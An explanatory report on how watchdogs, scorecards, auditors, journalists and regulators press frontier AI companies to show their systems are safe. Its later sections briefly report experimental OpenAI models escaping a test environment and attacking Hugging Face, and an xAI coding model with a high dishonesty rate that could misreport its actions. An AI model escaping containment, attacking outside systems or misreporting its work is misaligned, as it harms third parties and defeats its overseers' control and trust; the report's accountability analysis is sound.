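# Outside pressure on AI companies to show their systems are safe: audits, certificates and their limits

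## What an outside safety check is and who demands one

An outside safety check is an examination of an AI company's models, practices or claims by people who do not work for the company. It can range from a test of a single model to an audit of the whole company. Watchdogs, which are organisations independent of companies and government that monitor companies and publicise their failings, demand these checks, as do journalists, regulators and the people who buy, insure or finance AI. Much of the demand is directed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies still mostly judge the safety of their own systems.

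A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which it skipped, and what the model did before anyone outside saw it. It also makes money by releasing the model, preferably before a rival does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Buyers suffer too, because they can't distinguish a careful developer that pays for real testing from a careless one that can make the same claims for less money.

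Publishing everything would not fix this. Some of what an outsider would need to know, such as exactly how a model might help someone make a weapon, should stay confidential, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to see the confidential material and report on it. Miles Brundage, the lead author, is an advocate who spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that the companies "kind of write their own rules." The industry agrees with him on this point. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the large developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, who may bring in outsiders when and as deeply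 as the developer thinks useful.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for terms used in checking, sorts checks by who does them. A first-party check is one a company does on itself. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a city that tests a face-recognition system for bias before buying it. A third-party check comes from someone independent of the company who has no such interest.

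Most of the confusion over audit terms concerns auditors hired by the developer, such as a consultancy paid to examine its model. By the usual convention, set out in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), this is a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls it second-party, because a contract ties the auditor to the developer. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls it internal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it external and keeps "third-party" for people the company did not hire, including journalists and non-profits. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is still the first party, while a consumer group is a second party because it represents users.

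In its plainest and broadest sense, a third party is any checker that is neither the company nor its customer. This includes both a paid auditor and a hostile newspaper, so the term alone doesn't show that a checker is independent. To judge that, one has to know who chose the checker, who paid, and who could have stopped the results from being published.

### Five words and a coffee pot

People also use "evaluation", "audit", "certification", "accreditation" and "conformity assessment" interchangeably. The example of a coffee pot can show how they differ.

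An evaluation is a test that produces a measurement. For example, a laboratory might fill an electric pot, switch it on and measure how hot the handle gets. Deciding whether 60 degrees is too hot is a separate step. In AI, an evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how often it correctly answers questions about growing viruses.

An audit needs criteria before it starts, and it ends in a conclusion. For example, a pot maker might say that it tests every batch and scraps any pot whose handle gets hotter than a set limit. An auditor visits the factory, reads the test records, may remeasure a few pots, and concludes whether the maker does what it says.

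A certification is a third party's written statement that the pot then meets a named standard. If the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". In accreditation, somebody examines the laboratory or the certifier and formally recognises it as competent and impartial, without rechecking the pot. In regulation, conformity assessment is the entire procedure for showing that the pot meets the legal requirements for sale, and for many products the law lets the maker carry it out alone.

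*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses a coffee pot to warn about scope, meaning what a check covers and what it leaves out. A standard that covers only the pot's cord doesn't address the heating element, so a pot could be correctly certified to that standard and still start a fire.

The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that there were no technical standards yet for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders mostly work from two sorts of document that the developers write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Typically, staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards,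 tests whether they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards and how it followed its framework.

### From claim to consequence

An outside check of an AI company's safety promise has six parts: a claim, a criterion, access to evidence, a finding, publication, and a consequence for the company. If one part fails, the others are largely wasted.

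An auditor can test a claim only if it is specific enough to be false. The Forum's example, "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", meets that condition, but "we take safety seriously" is too vague to test, however much access the auditor has. Raji and colleagues see the same weakness in audits of companies' environmental and social records, which cover subjects from global warming to executive pay and whose certificates can amount to "cheap talk".

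Next, somebody has to decide what "meaningfully" means. A quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to build a weapon. Face recognition testing offers a real example of a missing criterion. NIST tested commercial systems regularly for years and had the skill to measure differences between demographic groups but, as Raji and colleagues recount, failed to do so until outside researchers had published their own audit. The agency then found that systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

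Even with a good criterion, the checker needs to see the evidence. A tester who has only the public product cannot examine versions that the company uses in-house or sells to selected customers with fewer safeguards. Most outside assessments of AI still rest on public information, according to Brundage and colleagues. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in other fields, such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential records or premises.

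The finding depends on the checker's skill, time and freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Few organisations can do this work for frontier models, and without shared methods, two of them can examine the same model and get results that can't be compared. A developer can also change a model, or the software around it, at any time, and Brundage and colleagues think a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

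The public learns nothing from a finding kept under a nondisclosure agreement, and selective publicity can do harm. The face-recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups," based on a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues object that this did not address the legal and ethical problems with where the company got its pictures of faces. An auditor need not publish everything, though, and can release a summary while giving the full report to the board and a regulator, as long as the report reaches someone who can act on it.

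Often nobody acts on an outside audit, and even an accurate one can leave the product unchanged. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaigners. Only some of this work led to the kind of result an audit is meant to produce, such as a recall, a redesign or a change of policy.

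### Who can press, and with what

Consequences come from people with some power over the company. Watchdogs and journalists can use publicity. They can investigate a company without its permission, working from what its product does in public or what insiders tell them, and then embarrass it or file a complaint with a regulator. They cannot make a company open its files, and Birhane and colleagues note that outside auditors risk retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish. Where the law allows, regulators can demand documents, impose fines or keep a product off the market, but they tend to lack staff. For this reason, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in the US Congress, called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission.

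Customers, insurers and investors can apply financial pressure. A bank or a government department can refuse to buy a model that no independent auditor has examined. An insurer can require an audit before it offers cover, or refuse to cover harms from AI, as some already do. An investor can withhold funding or, once a company is listed, sue if the share price falls because of a risk that no auditor examined. Brundage has high hopes of all three, and told Kahn that insurance is "moving quickly". This is a forecast, and Brundage's institute has taken a donation from an AI insurer. Customers who badly want the best model on the market also have little power to demand an audit.

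### How the demand grew

Outsiders first tested algorithms without permission. In the 2010s academics, journalists and campaigners examined software used in criminal justice, hiring, advertising and face recognition, and some of their findings led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls. Attention then spread to the developers of general-purpose models. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving third-party auditors privileged and secured access to check developers' safety claims, but acknowledged that nobody had yet established how to audit an AI system. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a legally non-binding promise to the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release.

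Legal duties came later and remain patchy. In 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, asked developers whose models might pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for an external auditor (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire one by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would go further and let the government block dangerous models.

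### Telling whether pressure worked

Pressure on a company can change what it publishes (disclosure), what it does (conduct), and what happens to people (harm). Posting a new safety framework on a website is a change in disclosure. If the company later holds back a model because a test under that framework went badly, its conduct has changed. The purpose of the pressure is to reduce harm, but that is much harder to measure.

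A well-known case from outside AI shows how different these effects can be. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. The economists Jin and Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. Better disclosure had apparently improved restaurants' conduct and thereby reduced harm. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading.

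The figure of 20 percent rested on a comparison of changes:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)

Subtracting the change in the rest of California should remove the effect of anything happening statewide. (Jin and Leslie also used digestive illnesses unrelated to food as a second comparison.) The method works only if illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the rest of the state. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reviewed 26 years of hospital data and found that the trends had differed. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, and illness across the region fell steeply afterwards. When they ran the original calculation on Southern California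 counties that had not changed their grading, they got almost the same "effect".

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend the decline relative to the rest of the state, but accept that it is statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues undermined the evidence on harm but did not re-examine the results on inspection scores and customers, so those still stand.

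There is even less to compare among AI companies. Suppose a watchdog gives a developer a poor mark in spring, and the developer publishes a safety framework in summer. The poor mark may have prompted the framework, but a law may have been about to require one, a rival may have just published one, a large customer may have asked for one, or the company may have had a draft since winter. A useful test, which Ho and colleagues applied, is whether companies that nobody had criticised did the same thing at the same time. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, all watching the same legislatures and one another, so there is often no unaffected group to compare. Better evidence then comes from details of the case, such as an internal document, or a change that closely matches the complaint and follows it within days. A company's own explanation can also help, though the company may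 have reasons to flatter a critic or to deny that it listened to one.

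## Public scorecards of company safety practice

A public scorecard grades several companies on the same questions and shows the results side by side. The raters are usually nonprofits or academics, and they rely on company publications, news reporting and the answers company staff choose to give in a questionnaire.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent scorecard of frontier developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, says it hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" by grading companies in a way that makes them easy to compare.

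### How the AI Safety Index works

The summer 2026 edition is the fourth and covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard, but also made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether employees have a safe way to report dangers. The indicators belong to six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety domain covers a company's plans for keeping control of future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

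Most of the evidence came from public system cards, research papers, company policies and press reports. To fill the gaps, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. The Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI did not.

In June seven outside experts, most of them academics, received the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use, where a B is 3.0, a C+ is 2.3, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. It then averaged them twice:

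domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers who graded that domain

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (C+), and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33 (F). The table compares the summer results with those of the previous winter's edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

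| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 (F) |

No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety in the summer edition. None had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much an AI improves people's ability to do something dangerous. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

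### OpenAI's missing plus

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, more than twice as much, but its grade remained a C.

Very small differences of opinion could account for OpenAI's drop. If all seven reviewers graded the company in all six domains, they gave it 42 grades. Raising one of these from a C to a C+ would add 0.3 ÷ 42, or about 0.007, to the overall score, so about three such changes would restore the plus. Some reviewers skipped some domains, so fewer might be enough.

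Two of the eight winter reviewers had also left, a new one had joined, and the Future of Life Institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military uses of AI. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is therefore no evidence that it became less safe. In its written account of the results, the institute still calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+, although its table lists a C. The index's web page describes a scale without pluses or minuses, on which OpenAI would have got a C both times. OpenAI's score rose over the year, from 2.10 in summer 2025, also a C, to 2.28.

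Changes in a grade within one domain can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from a B to a C+, but the company moved into first place in that domain because Anthropic's grade fell too. Both companies' testing may have got worse, or the reviewers may have expected more as the models became more capable.

Larger changes in score deserve more attention. xAI's score fell by about half a point, and Meta's rose by about a fifth of a point. Some of this may reflect whether they answered the survey. xAI had always answered before but did not this time, while Meta answered after ignoring the survey in winter. Answering is one of the indicators, and a company that doesn't answer also gives the reviewers less information. But the reviewers had other reasons to lower xAI's score, including reports of people using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

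### Stanford's count of disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, measures only how much developers disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators and gives one point for each item the company discloses, even if the information is alarming. Some indicators cover how the company built its main model, such as where it got the training data and how much energy it used. Others cover the model itself, including which risks the company tested for. The rest cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model.

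*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, gave 13 companies an average of 41 points, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), highlights the fall in its title but cautions that the criteria had changed for the first time. The lower average may therefore partly reflect the new criteria.

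Only 9 of the 100 indicators in 2025 were the same as the year before. The researchers adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 from scratch. They also made some points harder to earn. Previously, a company could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the specific abilities it had worked on in the later stages of training.

The companies had changed as well. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney joined the index, and the last two got only 14 points each, the lowest scores of all. Just 7 companies sent in a report on themselves, down from 14 in 2024, and the researchers had to hunt for information about the other 6. (One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy.)

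Comparing the same companies across years avoids the second problem. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. But the 2025 test was harder than the 2024 one, though high scores were still possible, since IBM got a record 95 points.

The most convincing evidence of a real decline is in individual answers. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although the index still had indicators for all three.

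### Scoring frameworks and promises

Other raters concentrate on what companies have promised to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score up to 100 percent on each criterion, and it got less credit for writing "we may consider" than "we will". Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The business-software developer Cohere got the lowest, 8 percent, and the median was 18.

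Low scores are unsurprising when AI companies are compared with industries that have had decades to work out their rules. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best rival on each criterion. It would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

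However, these scores are based on documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that a careful company that writes little down may score too low, and a company that writes detailed commitments and ignores them may score too high. xAI committed in its framework to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a system card. A draft of the framework also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version left the thresholds out.

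The focus on documents also explains why scorecards can disagree. SaferAI's researchers put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more definite commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who also considered research and testing, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Documents also go out of date, and Anthropic's 34 percent is for a framework it replaced in February 2026.

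In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies made from 2023 onwards. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for published evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13 percent.

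The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A company that got zero may still protect its weights, because the score meant only that the researchers hadn't found enough public evidence, and companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Several of the companies also barely develop models of their own.

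Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is fair to judge such prominent public promises on public evidence. They also believe companies could disclose more without harming their security or profits. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but a company may have kept a promise without publishing evidence of it.

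### How far to trust the raters

The Future of Life Institute also can't verify what companies tell it, and has to assume that official reports are true. It doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. To avoid relying only on company documents, the institute includes each model's results on standard safety tests, along with press reports and lawsuits about harm. It acknowledges that this still understates the harm, since no standard test measures, for example, the effects of chatbots on education.

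The institute also campaigns for more AI regulation, which gives it a reason to want low grades. When the winter 2025 edition was released, The American Bazaar quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. The institute's views also shape some of the questions. Three of the ten information-sharing indicators cover whether a company answered the institute's survey, what position it takes on AI safety laws, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against developing superintelligence.

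The institute defends the grades by saying that outside reviewers assign them. It says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, nobody outside it can check whether campaigners grade more harshly than professors.

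Still, the three questionable information-sharing indicators probably have little effect on the rankings. They would make up only 5 percent of the overall score if reviewers gave all ten information-sharing indicators equal weight. If readers who think existential risk is far-fetched left out that domain, the top four companies would stay in the same order and Mistral would still be last. The rankings are therefore more robust than the grades, which depend on how strict the reviewers' standards are.

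SaferAI has a conflict of interest because it helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework and then ranked that framework third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores so that anyone can challenge them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence on safety frameworks, though not its scores, so the two organizations' assessments of a framework are not fully independent.

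### Whether ratings change companies

Some of the best evidence that ratings can change conduct comes from research on pollution. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by the business scholars Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, examined several hundred American firms and the environmental ratings that an independent agency produced for ethical investors. Many firms received their first rating because the agency had expanded its coverage, not because of anything they had done. This gave the researchers a kind of comparison group that is missing among frontier AI developers. Firms with poor ratings went on to reduce their toxic emissions more than firms with better ratings or none. The improvement came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms that had cheap ways to improve.

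Restaurant hygiene grades are a weaker precedent for AI scorecards, even apart from the dispute over whether they reduced illness. A hygiene inspector goes into the kitchen, whereas most AI raters read what the company has written about itself. A company can improve those documents without changing anything else.

Among AI companies, the clearest effect of scorecards is more disclosure. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, the Stanford team kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies to submit reports. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company also scored in 2023 revealed something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so there is little doubt that it prompted the disclosures. The effect didn't last. Half as many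 companies sent a report the following year.

Wan and colleagues also noticed that the five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in an excellent one. This would fit Chatterji and Toffel's finding that poor ratings are what prompt a response, although five companies are weak evidence for the explanation.

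The AI Safety Index has also led companies to disclose some information, because the institute publishes their survey answers. In the winter 2025 edition, the institute credited Anthropic with sharing details of its whistleblowing policy and promising to publish it soon, and Anthropic had published it by summer. The institute also found that five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe could explain this just as well.

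### Pledges to pause

Several frontier developers once pledged to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous for the safeguards they had. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 these pledges had been weakened or abandoned by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic had been prepared to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but under its new framework it will only consider a pause, depending partly on what they do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

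A serious argument for making a pause conditional on rivals also pausing is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones can overtake it, and the world may be no safer. The institute's reviewers reply that when every company makes its standards depend on everyone else's, they can all lower them together. The reviewers want each company to promise to stop regardless of the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, verifiably do the same.

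The four companies retreated from their safety commitments while the institute was grading them, but this had little effect on their grades. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in winter to a B- in summer. Meta's rose from a D+ to a C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from a C+ to a C. The reviewers admired the detail in Anthropic's framework and its provisions for outside review. The index has no rule for how much a broken pledge should count against such strengths, so a company that looked only at its grade would conclude that it could drop its most demanding promise and still get a better mark.

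The reviewers' written comments were much harsher, and they did attract publicity. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the weakened commitments ahead of the rankings. The institute has told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course.

Without the index, these companies might have dropped their pledges sooner or more completely. But the polluters Chatterji and Toffel studied improved mostly where it was cheap, and the same seems to be true of AI developers. Publishing a whistleblowing policy costs a developer very little. A developer that paused alone could lose its lead over its rivals, and no company is likely to give that up for a better grade.

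## Accusations by watchdog groups and investigations by journalists

A watchdog group can pick one promise a company made and try to show that the company broke it, rather than grade everything the company does. Journalists do similar work, but they also use leaked documents and confidential sources to reveal things the company never published. Both produce specific charges that the company has to admit, deny or explain.

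### How a watchdog builds a case

A watchdog collects a company's written promises, mainly its safety framework and any pledges it has made to governments. It keeps copies because companies revise these documents. When the company releases a model, the watchdog compares the system card with these promises and notes every test or safeguard that the company promised but doesn't report. It then publishes its findings and tries to get a response by asking the company, giving the findings to a reporter, or complaining to a regulator.

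When a watchdog group judges a company's claims by the company's own criteria, the company can't easily dismiss the standard as unfair. But the group has limited access to the company's internal work, and a safeguard missing from the system card may still exist there.

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a watchdog's finding that one of them has not done so can now be evidence of a legal violation.

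### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, roughly the ability to automate serious hacking. OpenAI wasn't sure the model had this ability, but took the cautious view because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

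Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

The missing safeguards were protections against misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The dispute is about one entry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework. In simplified form, the entry for High cybersecurity capability reads:

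| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks |
| Risks | People carry out more attacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" |

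OpenAI's framework includes a condition about long-range autonomy under risks but not under safeguards. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project concluded that any model with High cybersecurity capability needs the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which it believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks. OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the system card, where it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

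OpenAI's reading is defensible, because the framework describes its safeguards as specific to particular risks, and the risk from a misaligned model is the one that depends on autonomy. But another passage supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI lists arguments it could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have documented its case that the model lacked autonomy instead of skipping the requirement.

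Even on OpenAI's reading, it is unclear whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI itself thought its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that it was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the realistic, multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

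OpenAI also handled its uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't measure that properly either. If it had been equally cautious in both cases, its own interpretation would have required the safeguards.

OpenAI probably didn't have them. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. So if the Midas Project's interpretation is right, OpenAI has come close to admitting the breach.

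### What California did next

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The action it has since announced concerns a different event. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and demanded information from OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

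He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It also alleges, much as the Midas Project did, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation and court orders to stop the alleged practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

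The February accusation had little visible effect on OpenAI. The company had already published its interpretation of the framework when it released the model. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) links those changes to an unreleased model's access to outside systems during testing, a much better explanation than the accusation six months earlier.

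In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, which is easier to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to comply with SB 53, covers four kinds of risk, including loss of control over a model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

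OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but they are missing from the published system cards.

### xAI's honesty limit

xAI's safety framework of August 2025 contained an unusually precise promise. The company set a limit of 50 percent on its models' dishonesty rate in MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it doesn't believe when under pressure. A week later it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, as the essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out.

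xAI argued in the model card (its name for a system card) that the result was not a serious concern, because it didn't expect people to use a coding model as a general-purpose assistant. That may be a reason for a different limit for coding models, but xAI hadn't set one. It is also a weak reason, since coding agents can take actions on a computer, and a dishonest one could misreport what it has done. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

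There is no sign that xAI held back or changed the model in response. In a new framework published on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) declared that it complied with SB 53. The law took effect two days later, which explains the timing better than a watchdog's criticism from the autumn.

Stein-Perlman could identify xAI's broken promise only because the company had published both the limit and the test result. xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card in July (Fortune, 2025), so the card for Grok Code Fast 1 was an improvement in disclosure, even though it exposed the broken promise.

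### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google, xAI and other developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and a more detailed one at the end of April. Google said the March release was "experimental", but the public could already use the model, so its risks extended beyond the company.

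PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, took up the case. In June, its supporters held a mock trial of Google outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians, including MPs and members of the House of Lords, had signed an open letter organised by PauseAI accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

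Google had published the missing card two months before the protest, so the protest and the letter could only have affected later releases. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day the model launched that November. The campaign may have helped, but so may the complaints from journalists and researchers that spring, or the new laws then approaching in California and Europe.

### Reuters and Meta's rules for chatbots

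Journalists have gotten companies to respond much faster. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them but before the article appeared. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the updated document.

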